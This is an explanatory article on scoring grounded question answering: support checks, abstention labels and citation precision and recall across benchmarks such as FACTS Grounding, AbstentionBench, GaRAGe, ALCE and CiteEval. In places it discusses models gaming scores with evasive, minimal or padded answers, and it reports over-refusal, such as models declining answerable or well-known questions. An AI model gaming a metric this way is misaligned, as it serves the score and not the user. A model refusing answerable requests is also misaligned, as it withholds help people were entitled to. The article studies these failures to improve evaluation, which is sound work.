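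The score compares a system's sentences with a list that annotators prepared in advance, so a system also loses credit for good evidence that the annotators missed. After the competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims on which at least one system had lost the point. They found 308 more sets of valid evidence, and 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that Wikipedia did support or refute. A grader that tests entailment directly does not rely on an incomplete list, but it makes errors of its own.

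*DataTrace* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that look for the root cause of a problem in data. It reports accuracy with and without the requirement for evidence. Among eight open-weight models, the largest gap between the two scores was 7 percentage points, or about nine of the 128 cases.

### Supported but evasive answers

FEVER lets a system choose from only three labels. A system that answers in free text can also avoid a penalty by stating something that the passages entail but that does not answer the question. For example, a model asked when the Orrin Bridge opened could reply that it opened before it was widened. Passage 1 entails this, so a test that checks only for support would give the reply full marks.

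*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* prevents this by first checking whether a response addresses the request, and only then whether the document supports it. The benchmark has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and an instruction to use only that document. One request asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply that the company "faced challenges" fails the first check because it gives none of the reasons in the report. A response that passes the first check still fails if the document doesn't support every claim that needs support, even if the unsupported claim is true.

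In the original version, three models acted as judges, and a response failed the first check only if all three agreed that it did not address the request. This filter lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, still uses the benchmark and describes the filter as a guard against models gaming the score with minimal answers. The filter catches the vaguest replies, but a response that gives only two of five reasons might still pass.

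FACTS Grounding gives evasive responses, unsupported responses and abstentions the same score of 0. In the terms above, L and m are both 0, so a model should attempt an answer if it has any chance of producing a fully supported one. This does little harm here because the document contains what each request needs, so declining would be a mistake. But a high score does not show whether a model would decline if the answer were missing.

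*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which keeps the requests but averages the scores of two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In its first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1 and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2. The margins of error are about two points for most models, so the order of the three models just below the top means little, and two of those three are also the judges. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead by March 2026 with 76.17 percent. The best score in the original version was 83.6 percent, but it is not directly comparable because the judges have changed.

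### One statement or the whole answer

FACTS Grounding scores whole answers, so a model can score 74 even if far fewer than a quarter of its statements lack support. If a response makes ten statements and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being supported, all ten will be supported 74 percent of the time. With twenty statements, the figure falls to 54 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows how strongly length affects the score.

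The alternative is to score each statement. FActScore splits a text into single-fact claims and checks each one against a source, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) explains. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

Suppose two models each write 100 answers, with ten statements in each answer. The first makes one unsupported statement in every answer. The second writes 90 answers with full support and 10 with none. Both models support 90 percent of their statements, but the first has no fully supported answers, while 90 percent of the second's are fully supported. A user would need both scores to know what to expect. Every answer from the first model needs checking, though each contains little to correct. The second model is usually reliable, but one in ten of its answers is useless.

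The two methods also reward different ways of writing. Under an average over statements, a model can raise its score by padding an answer with safe remarks from the passages, because these are more likely to be supported than the rest. Under the rule for whole answers, padding gains nothing and every doubtful statement is a risk, so the model does best to say as little as the relevance check allows. A test could instead give 1 point for each supported statement and deduct L for each unsupported one. The model should then include a statement only if its chance of being supported is above t. Such a test would have to ignore statements that do not help answer the question, because otherwise padding would raise the score even more than it does under averaging.

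Failing the whole answer makes most sense when a reader cannot tell which part is wrong. Parcalabescu points out in *Bounding Hallucinations* that if a system gets nine questions in ten right, a person has to check all ten to find the wrong one. The same is true of ten statements in a medical summary. But the rule gives the same 0 to an answer with one unsupported detail and to one that is wholly invented, so it does little to help a developer find what went wrong.

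Scoring each statement is more informative than giving the whole response a single verdict, but it requires more checking. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle contradictory evidence, checks each claim against each document, so an answer with 20 claims and 10 documents needs 200 checks. A test can often report both scores from the same checks. For example, two of the three original FACTS judges labelled a response sentence by sentence, and the benchmark then reduced those labels to one verdict.

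### When a true answer helps the user

The main objection to penalizing true answers is that people usually want them. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose when it is strictly instructed to answer only from the passages. The model it tested was right 83.7 percent of the time without passages, about six points more than with the passages that search found. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when limited to the search results. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined all 147 times. The comparison is not exact, because the test without passages needed a different instruction, and the questions concerned well-known subjects. Still, a test that penalizes answers from memory would score those refusals as correct, even though the answers would have been more useful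 to the user.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) counts the correct answer, "William Shakespeare", as a failure when a model must say who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* from a passage that mentions only *Hamlet*. The paper's reasons are that users cannot check the answer against the sources, and that answering from memory produces false answers when the model's memory is wrong. The first reason is weak for a fact that anyone can look up. The second depends on how often memory is wrong, which L already reflects if graders can detect the errors.

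*ERA* (2026), a training method, rejects only some unsupported answers. If the search fails but the model has the answer in memory, the method favors giving that answer. If the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the passages, the method rejects even a correct response as a lucky guess. A test based on this distinction would first have to establish which answers each model has in memory, and would then mark the same response differently for different models.

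The reply to the objection is that in some uses the passages are the only authority. Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who finds a defect and notifies the supplier by signed letter 15 working days later. The contract allows only ten, but the search misses that clause and returns only the one that requires written notice. A model that relies on the retrieved clause will conclude that the notice is valid. Its training cannot correct this error, because each supplier negotiates its own terms.

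That explains why a model should decline when private documents don't contain the answer, but not whether tests about public facts should penalise true answers that the passages don't support. Parcalabescu, whose employer Aleph Alpha developed a training method for this behaviour, argues that models have memorised many benchmark answers, so giving credit for them would reward answering from memory, which fails on documents the model has never seen. Parcalabescu concedes in the same article, however, that not every question needs a document. Similarly, Do Rosario and colleagues expect a system that answers public questions from memory to invent answers about private ones, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. A system might well behave differently when it has no memorised answer to draw on.

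The penalty is easiest to defend when the instructions confine the model to the passages, because an answer from memory then breaks them. For a general assistant, giving true answers full credit and scoring support separately would reflect the user's interests better. A response can also acknowledge that the passages lack the answer and then supply it from memory: "The passages do not say. From general knowledge, it was Karl Brandt." A grader could count this as an abstention with a labelled addition, and keep the penalty for answers that present remembered facts as if they came from the passages. The response would fail under the FACTS rules, which bar all outside knowledge.

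### A faithful answer to a false passage

Suppose again that Passage 1 misprints the year, and that the Orrin Bridge really opened in 1932. Under the formula above, the answer "1931 [1]" loses L because it is false. The true answer, "1932", loses m because no passage supports it. With both penalties, the model scores best by declining to answer, although the question is answerable.

For a task confined to the passages, "1931 [1]" should earn full marks. The formula then needs one more term. Let f be the probability that an answer is supported but false. The expected score becomes

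s + f − m(p − s) − L(1 − p − f),

and when m equals L it depends only on s + f, the total chance of support. FACTS Grounding follows the same principle, since a model may not bring in outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document.

Models do not rely fully on supplied passages that are false. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) gave six models sets of 20 sentences on each of 20 topics, and made some sets false by swapping the names of people and places. All six drew less on the text when it was false, though they still followed it in part. Drawing less on false text would raise their scores if a grader compared answers with the truth, but lower them if it checked whether the text supported the answers.

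An answer can get full marks for faithfulness and still be unsafe to use. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that the model that strictly followed its instruction also repeated errors that the experimenters had planted in the passages, because it was not allowed to rely on anything else.

Sometimes the passages disagree. If a fourth passage said that the bridge opened in 1932, passage 1 would still support the answer "1931 [1]", but that answer would leave out the disagreement. A faithful reply would give both dates and cite the passage for each. A grader that stops at the first supporting passage cannot tell the two replies apart, so *ConflictScore* checks every claim against every document.

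## Deciding which questions should be declined

A test can mark an abstention right or wrong only if someone has labelled the question answerable or unanswerable. This is easy with three short passages about bridges, but a real test has hundreds or thousands of questions, often with many pages of text for each. The test makers can write questions that have no answer, remove the passage that holds the answer, pay people to read every passage, or ask a model to judge. All four methods mislabel some questions, and a model that reads the passages correctly is penalised on those questions.

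### Writing questions that a passage only seems to answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. For each paragraph of a Wikipedia article, a worker wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from that paragraph. The questions had to refer to things named in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without giving its name, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked for the name of the treaty, so a program that looks for a nearby title will choose the Act.

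Without these rules, a program could spot unanswerable questions because they shared few words with the paragraph, or because the paragraph contained nothing of the right type, such as a company or a date. When people or programs wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the planted answer about half the time.

The researchers then read 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that the paragraph answered 7 of them. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 3 and 14 percent.

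### Taking the evidence away

An easier way to get unanswerable questions is to take answerable ones and swap their passages for others. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried this with paragraphs from the same article that shared words with the question. Their best program scored 83.0 on a test built this way, compared with 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. Many of the new paragraphs had little to do with the question, which made the mismatch easy to spot. Swapping can also produce wrong labels, because the new paragraph may state the same answer in different words.

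Testers can also make a question unanswerable by deleting the information needed to answer it. For *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took maths and science problems and removed everything before the final question. One problem was reduced to "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" and four options about parts of a cell. Nobody could answer that without the missing text, so the "unanswerable" label is safe, but a model called s1.1 still picked an option. Deletion is riskier when a question makes sense on its own. The researchers rejected a version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, because many of the queries labelled "unanswerable" could be answered without the passage. Those labels could have been kept in a test that only accepted answers supported by the passages.

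Deletion has the advantage of producing two versions of a question, one that a model should answer and one that it should decline. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data from 18 scientific tasks and added an option stating that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose this option when it had the data, and chose it 59 percent of the time when it did not. When the option was not offered, the model still earned credit for the original answer in 85 percent of the runs with no data.

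*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows why both versions are needed. It replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74 percent of the altered questions, but it had also abstained on 63 percent with the correct option present, so the first figure alone would overstate its ability to detect a missing answer. Across eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

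### Reading every passage

Swapping and deleting work only if the tester knows which passage holds the answer. With ordinary search results, someone has to read every passage to find out. For *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to do this for 2,366 questions and 35,351 passages, about 15 per question. The annotators marked each passage as answering the question, related to it, outdated, of unknown date or irrelevant. They then wrote an answer from the relevant passages or stated that these were insufficient. A model should decline the 427 questions (18 percent) for which the passages were insufficient.

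The passage labels allow a stricter factuality score. The Relevance-Aware Factuality score is the share of responses that address the request without a major problem and in which the relevant passages support every sentence that needs support. GPT-4o judged both conditions. The best of the 11 models, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 60.7 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 59.4 percent. Gemini scored 70.5 percent when any supplied passage counted as support, so roughly one in nine of its responses passed only because of passages that the annotators had not marked as relevant.

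The prompt instructed the models to say when the search results did not contain enough information. GPT-4o did this most often, but on only 31.1 percent of the 427 questions. False abstentions were rare, at 3.3 percent or less for every model. These models date from 2024. A few wrong labels cannot explain such a high failure rate.

Even so, the labels do not quite match the task of answering from the passages alone. When passages contradicted each other, annotators searched Google to see which was right, so a label could depend on evidence the model never saw. An independent check of 300 written answers found support for 97 percent of their claims. This is reassuring about the written answers, but a different check would be needed to find any answer the annotators overlooked among the 427.

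### Asking a model whether the passages suffice

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the passages were sufficient to answer each question. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, work through them and then give a yes or no. With one worked example and no reference answer, it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. A smaller model that checked whether the passages entailed the reference answer agreed on 83 percent and missed 27 percent of the cases that people had judged sufficient.

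The 115 human labels also give the cleanest view of what models did when the passages were insufficient:

| Model | Sufficient passages: correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Insufficient passages: correct / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
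| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

The models answered correctly 8 to 23 percent of the time when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues emphasise a much higher range, 35 to 62 percent, which comes from larger datasets labelled by a model. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but wrong labels may explain some of the gap. The labelling model marked 55.4 percent of a MuSiQue sample as insufficient, although the dataset's makers consider every question in that sample answerable. GPT-4o correctly answered 61 percent of the questions marked insufficient. Either the labelling model or the dataset must be wrong about many of these questions, and the 115 human labels cannot show which because they include none from MuSiQue.

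Joren and colleagues list other reasons a model may answer correctly. It has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, the passages may supply the one fact missing from its memory, or its memory may already contain the whole answer. They believe memory explains most cases, but they also report that models still gave many correct answers after the researchers removed the questions each model could answer without passages.

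A label of "insufficient" is therefore a poor predictor of whether an answer will be wrong. A product that declined every question with that label would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the label with the model's own confidence, which raised selective accuracy by up to about 10 percent. In a test confined to the passages, however, a correct answer does not disprove the label, so the tester has to check whether the passages support the answer. If they do, the label is wrong, and if they don't, the answer came from memory or luck.

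Insufficient passages can also be worse than none. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the same researchers, report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly without passages and 66.1 percent incorrectly with insufficient ones. Questions for which a search finds too little may be harder anyway, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

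### Missing context and training for reasoning

Twelve of the datasets and subsets in AbstentionBench test underspecified context, where the text lacks a detail needed to answer the question. Only a few, such as SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER (questions about research papers), resemble tests of answering from supplied passages. The others include maths problems and medical cases with facts removed.

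Results vary widely among these datasets. In Inspect Evals' re-run of *AbstentionBench*, which used up to 100 questions per dataset, Llama 3.1 8B declined 83 percent of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, 76 percent in SQuAD 2.0, 71 percent in QASPER and 37 percent in MediQ, a medical set. Over all the datasets, only 54 percent of its abstentions were on questions it should have declined. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, found few false abstentions on most datasets, so they concentrated on missed abstentions.

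Their most striking finding concerns models trained to reason at length before answering. They compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from, over the whole benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
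| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average while accuracy rose slightly. The models' reasoning often included a note that something was missing, but they then assumed a value and answered anyway. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, declined 66 percent, close to GPT-4o's 69 percent. Other stages of training can also do harm. In the Tülu models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, abstention on underspecified context had already dropped sharply when the models were first trained to follow instructions.

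Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six open families, using samples from AbstentionBench and a set of maths problems with one fact removed. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were generally better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning.

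Instructions can recover much of the loss. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that Qwen3-4B declined 47 percent of unanswerable maths, history and science questions. Adding two sentences that told it to answer if it could and abstain otherwise raised this to 75 percent, while false abstentions rose only from 0 to 0.6 percent. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made a larger model, GPT-5.4, abstain less, but the task was to judge instructions to a robot from images. All this evidence applies only indirectly to answering from passages, because most of the questions came without a passage.

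### Questions that resist a yes-or-no label

Suppose a user asks when the Orrin Bridge opened and who designed it. The passages give the year but not the designer, so the best reply gives the year, cites Passage 1 and says that the passages don't name the designer. The question is unanswerable under a strict label, which requires the passages to contain the whole answer. It is answerable under Song and colleagues' lenient label, which requires the passages to entail only one claim from the reference answer. Declining entirely is therefore correct only under the strict label. The partial reply is acceptable under the lenient label, but its score under the strict one depends on the grader. Kirichenko and colleagues would count it as an abstention, while a stricter grader would count it as a failure to abstain.

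A lenient label counts a question as answerable if the passages entail any claim in the reference answer, while a strict label requires them to entail every claim. Choosing one over the other can change the labels of most questions in a dataset. If each reference answer has three claims and the passages entail each claim with an independent probability of one-half, 87.5 percent of questions are answerable under the lenient label and 12.5 percent under the strict one. The real gap is usually smaller because related facts tend to appear together. A tester can avoid the choice by labelling each claim separately. If the passages support the year but not the designer, the tester then expects an answer for the year and an abstention for the designer.

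Contradictory passages cause a similar problem. Joren and colleagues call them insufficient unless they also contain enough information to tell which answer applies. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) treats abstention as the correct response to contradictory passages. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in all of these cases, while many other models relied on a single source. But Claude also declined 26 percent of the benchmark's answerable questions, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5, so its perfect score on contradictions may partly reflect a general tendency to decline. A test with a separate label for conflicts could instead reward replies that report the disagreement.

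Some inferences need common knowledge. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They count the passages as sufficient if the text also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, although the reader must already know that this is impossible from Texas. Yet their model labelled the passages insufficient in one case where the reader only had to infer that the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

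Wherever a test draws this line, it should use the same one to label questions as answerable and to grade whether answers are supported. The grading prompt in GaRAGe allows outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". If a test labelled the question about Ali answerable but its support grader rejected the inference, a model would lose points if it answered and be marked as falsely abstaining if it declined.

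### What a wrong label costs

If 5 of 100 questions labelled unanswerable do have answers in the passages, a perfect reader answers those 5 and declines the other 95. At an error penalty of 4, it loses 20 points, while a program that always abstains loses none. With correct labels, the same five answers would have earned 5 points, so the labelling errors lower the perfect reader's score by 25 points. A weaker reader that finds only two of the five answers loses 8 points and therefore outscores the perfect reader.

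The loss grows in proportion to the penalty, reaching 45 points at L = 9. If 7 in 100 labels were wrong, the rate Rajpurkar and colleagues found, the loss would be 28 points at L = 4. SQuAD 2.0 deducts nothing for errors, so its wrong labels lower scores less. About half its test questions are unanswerable, and if 7 percent of those labels are wrong, a perfect reader loses between 3 and 4 points out of 100. That is still a large part of the 6 points left to gain for a model that scores 94.

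Wrongly labelling a question answerable does less harm to a careful reader than wrongly labelling one unanswerable. If the passages contain no answer, a perfect reader declines and scores 0 under either label, but the wrong label raises its false abstention rate.

### Finding the wrong labels

The simplest check is to have people reread a random sample. If they find no errors among n labels, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. A clean sample of 100 still allows an error rate of 3 percent, which could lower a perfect reader's score by 12 points per 100 questions at L = 4. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes a clean sample of about 300 questions.

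Annotators also need to agree on the rules. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 450 questions from Natural Questions for which the original annotators had unanimously found no answer. New annotators searched the web for answers and sorted the questions into categories. At first their agreement was only about 70 percent. After they discussed the confusing cases, their agreement on new questions rose above 90 percent.

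Testers can look for questions wrongly labelled unanswerable by running several strong models on them, asking each to quote the sentence that contains the answer, and having a person read every case in which a model produces one. Joren and colleagues found some labelling errors by examining correct answers to questions whose passages were labelled insufficient. They also examined wrong answers to questions whose passages were labelled sufficient, and found reference answers that conflicted with the source.

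A label may be correct even when several models agree on an answer that contradicts it. The models may have memorized the same fact or chosen the same distractor, as reading models often did on SQuAD 2.0. They may also all miss the same hard-to-find answer, so people should check a sample of the undisputed labels too. If only one model's answers are used to identify disputed labels, the corrections will mostly remove errors that lowered that model's score, which will raise its score relative to the others.

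## Scoring citations and catching irrelevant ones

Citation recall and citation precision distinguish the three "1931" answers, which plain accuracy scored the same. Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark defines both measures so that a program can compute them.

### How ALCE scores a citation

ALCE's procedure has five steps:

1. Split the response into statements and note which passages each one cites, up to a limit of three.
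2. Join the passages that a statement cites and ask an entailment model whether together they entail it. If they do, the statement has a recall of 1. If they don't, or if it cites nothing, its recall is 0.
3. For each citation of a statement with a recall of 1, check whether the passage entails the statement alone, and whether the other cited passages still entail it without that one. The citation is irrelevant only if it fails alone and the others succeed without it.
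4. Give each irrelevant citation a precision of 0 and every other citation of a supported statement a precision of 1. All citations of a statement with a recall of 0 get a precision of 0.
5. Average recall over the statements and precision over the citations.

The last rule in step 4 is needed because a citation can fail to support a statement without meeting the definition of irrelevant. In "1931 [2]", Passage 2 does not support the year, but it doesn't meet the definition because removing it leaves no passages to support the year. Without the rule that the statement must have a recall of 1, the citation would count as precise.

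Gao and colleagues report the two averages separately. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If a response makes ten statements and gives a single, correct citation, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

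These are the scores for the bridge example, with "1931" expanded into a full sentence:

| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931 [1]" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "1931 [1][2]" | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| "1931 [2]" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Orrin Bridge opened three years before the Tessel Bridge [1][2]" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same comparison, citing [1][2][3] | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |

The comparison needs the opening years of both bridges. Neither bridge's passage supports it alone, but removing either one leaves the comparison unsupported, so both citations are precise. Passage 3 is about the ferries and supports no part of the comparison, so that citation is not precise.

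Like any test that checks only for support, these measures can reward a response that does not answer the question. Gao and colleagues tested a program that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. It scored 98.7 on both citation measures, but its responses contained 18.9 percent of the expected answers, compared with 40.4 percent for ChatGPT's.

Citation recall does catch many answers from memory. In another experiment, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each statement. The responses contained 38.3 percent of the expected answers, nearly as many as before, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7.

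### Where the irrelevance test goes wrong

Suppose a fourth passage also gives 1931 as the year the Orrin Bridge opened. The answer "1931 [1][4]" then has perfect precision, because each passage supports it alone. Gao and colleagues intended this, noting that human writers often cite more sources than they need and that readers may welcome several for an important claim such as medical advice.

The same repetition lowers the score of the comparison between the bridges. If the comparison cites [1][2][4], either Passage 1 or Passage 4 can be removed without losing support, because both give the Orrin Bridge's opening year. Neither supports the whole comparison alone, so both count as irrelevant and precision drops to 1/3. This is an error, because removing both would leave no source for that year, but the test removes only one citation at a time.

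When a statement is only partly supported, its citations get no credit, even if they are useful. "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 and Karl Brandt designed it [1]" has a recall of 0, so its citation also scores 0, although Passage 1 confirms the year. If the same claims are written as two sentences, with the citation after the first, recall is 1/2, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The higher score is partly fair, because the second version shows which claim has a source. But a model could also raise its score just by writing shorter sentences.

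The test can also reject a passage that explains the answer. Suppose a user asks when the New Bridge opened, and Passage 5 says that "New Bridge" is the local name for the Orrin Bridge. In the reply "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 [1][5]", Passage 1 supports the statement on its own, so Passage 5 counts as irrelevant. But without Passage 5, the reader would not know why the reply is about a bridge with a different name.

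Such mistakes are common enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues had people judge the same citations, ALCE's precision labels matched the human judgements 77.6 percent of the time. ALCE flagged about three-quarters of the citations that people considered irrelevant, but people accepted about a third of the citations it flagged. The researchers attribute these errors to the entailment model, which cannot recognise partial support.

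### Partial support

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had already used human judges to apply a rule that allows for partial support. As Gao and colleagues describe the rule, a citation is precise if it fully supports the statement. It is also precise if it partly supports the statement, all the citations together support it fully, and no single one does. This rule accepts all three citations in the comparison that cites [1][2][4]. Gao and colleagues could not automate it in 2023 because ChatGPT judged partial support poorly.

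Later models do better. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) asks questions about images and supplies both texts and images as evidence. It uses GPT-4.1 to grade support as 1 for full, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Recall is the average support that each sentence gets from all its citations together. For precision, GPT-4.1 grades each citation alone, and *MAVIS* averages the scores within each sentence and then across sentences.

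The table below applies the three methods to the bridge example, assuming that a passage with one of the two opening years partially supports the comparison. The middle column combines the rule from Liu, Zhang and Liang with ALCE's recall.

| Response | F1 under ALCE | F1 under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule | F1 under MAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931 [1][2]" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Comparison, citing [1][2] | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
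| Comparison, citing [1][2][3] | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Comparison, citing [1][2][4] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Opened in 1931 and Karl Brandt designed it [1]" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

MAVIS gives the partly supported statement some credit, but it also lowers the score of a perfectly cited comparison. Each of the two necessary passages gets 0.5, so the comparison scores no better than an answer with a useless citation. The same happens to any statement that draws on several passages, so a model could avoid the penalty by never combining evidence.

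The GPT-4.1 scores correlated strongly with human scores across 600 answers from two models, at 0.903 for recall and 0.803 for precision. This is good evidence that a model can apply a three-level scale much as people do. But the people used the same scale, so the correlation doesn't show that the scale is right. A model grader could also apply the rule from Liu, Zhang and Liang, which handles comparisons better.

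The definition of precision can change which model scores best. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's measures and with its own revised ones. In one set-up with seven models, Llama 3 8B ranked sixth on ALCE's precision measure, with 55.4, and first on the revised one, with 76.9. Llama 2 7B fell from first to sixth.

### Judging citations against everything supplied

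Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object to scoring citations by entailment alone. An entailment test covers only the passages the model cited, so it cannot show whether the model overlooked a better one. In their example, a response about inertia cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, but it is a poor source if the supplied passages include a physics book.

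Their second objection is that some sentences need no citation. A response may begin by restating the question or end with a calculation from its earlier sentences. ALCE gives such a sentence a recall of 0 if it cites nothing, and gives an abstention the same score unless the test excludes it. Annotators traced 87 percent of the statements in the CiteEval data to the supplied passages, 9.3 percent to earlier parts of the response, 3.1 percent to the model's memory and 0.6 percent to the question.

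For each statement that drew on the passages, the annotators listed the changes they would make to its citations and then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. They could delete a citation as misleading, redundant or weaker than another source, and add one to supply missing evidence. Under the rating guide, a statement with one slightly unnecessary citation can still get a 4. Several such citations reduce the rating to 3, and a statement whose citations are all irrelevant or misleading gets a 1.

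Xu and colleagues built an automatic version with GPT-4o and compared several measures with the human ratings on 1,000 responses:

| Measure | Grader | Correlation per statement | Correlation per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE-style recall | T5-XXL, an older entailment model | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| Recall with partial support (LQAC) | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval's automatic score | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

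The middle row suggests that much of ALCE's shortfall comes from its old grader and lack of partial credit, and less from its narrower criteria. CiteEval also has a built-in advantage, because its automatic score follows the same guidelines as the human raters. Its per-statement correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.469 when the comparison covered only statements with citations. Matching human scores is thus easier for missing citations than for bad ones.

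CiteEval does not rate statements that come wholly from the model's memory, since no passage could support them. This rule is a poor fit when answers must come only from the supplied passages, because "Karl Brandt [2]" would get no penalty for its citation. A test that used CiteEval would need a separate check for support, with its own penalty.

### What to charge for an irrelevant citation

A test can ignore irrelevant citations, let them lower F1, subtract a fixed cost for each or give the whole answer no credit. Suppose that exactly one supplied passage supports a statement, and that the model cites this passage along with some useless ones. With a fixed cost of 0.1 points, the scores are:

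| Passages cited | Ignore | F1 | Fixed cost of 0.1 | Void the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0 |

If a test ignores irrelevant citations, a model gets the best score by citing every passage it was given. The reader is then hardly better off than with no citations. The other three methods remove that incentive, but they differ in how they treat a model that is uncertain which passage to cite.

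Suppose only one passage supports the answer, and the model's first choice has a 70 percent chance of being that passage and its second choice a 20 percent chance. Citing both raises the chance that the reader finds the evidence from 70 to 90 percent. Under F1, citing both lowers the expected score from 0.70 to 0.60, because a second citation raises the score only if it is more than half as likely as the first to be right. If any irrelevant citation voids the answer, citing both lowers the expected score to 0, since at least one of the two must be irrelevant. If each irrelevant citation instead deducts 0.1, citing both raises the expected score from 0.67 to 0.79.

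In general, the correctness threshold formula applies, with the fixed penalty c in place of L. Citing another passage raises the expected score when the probability that it is the one supporting the statement is above c/(1 + c), which is about 9 percent for a penalty of 0.1.

The value of c should reflect how long a useless citation takes to check. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates took around 10 hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from answers to research questions. Each claim took roughly five minutes because they first had to understand the academic papers. A 100-word passage beside the answer takes seconds to read, so a test with short passages can justify a much smaller c than one that cites whole papers.

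F1 is also related to the reader's effort. If only one of a statement's k citations supports it, a reader who opens them in random order and stops at that one opens (k + 1)/2 on average. F1 for the statement is the reciprocal, 2/(k + 1), so each additional useless citation lowers it by less. The first lowers F1 by 0.33 and the ninth by only 0.02, although each adds an average of half a check to the reader's work. A fixed penalty would lower the score by the same amount for each useless citation.

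It is hard to justify voiding an answer because of an extra citation. The reader still gets a supported answer and loses only the time spent on the useless passage. Voiding also makes grading errors more serious, since about a third of the citations flagged by ALCE's test would be ones that people accept. CiteEval's human ratings also suggest a small penalty. Xu and colleagues estimated that missing evidence lowered those ratings more than citations that should be deleted did. However, annotators had been instructed to be lenient about a single unnecessary citation, so this result partly reflects the designers' own view.

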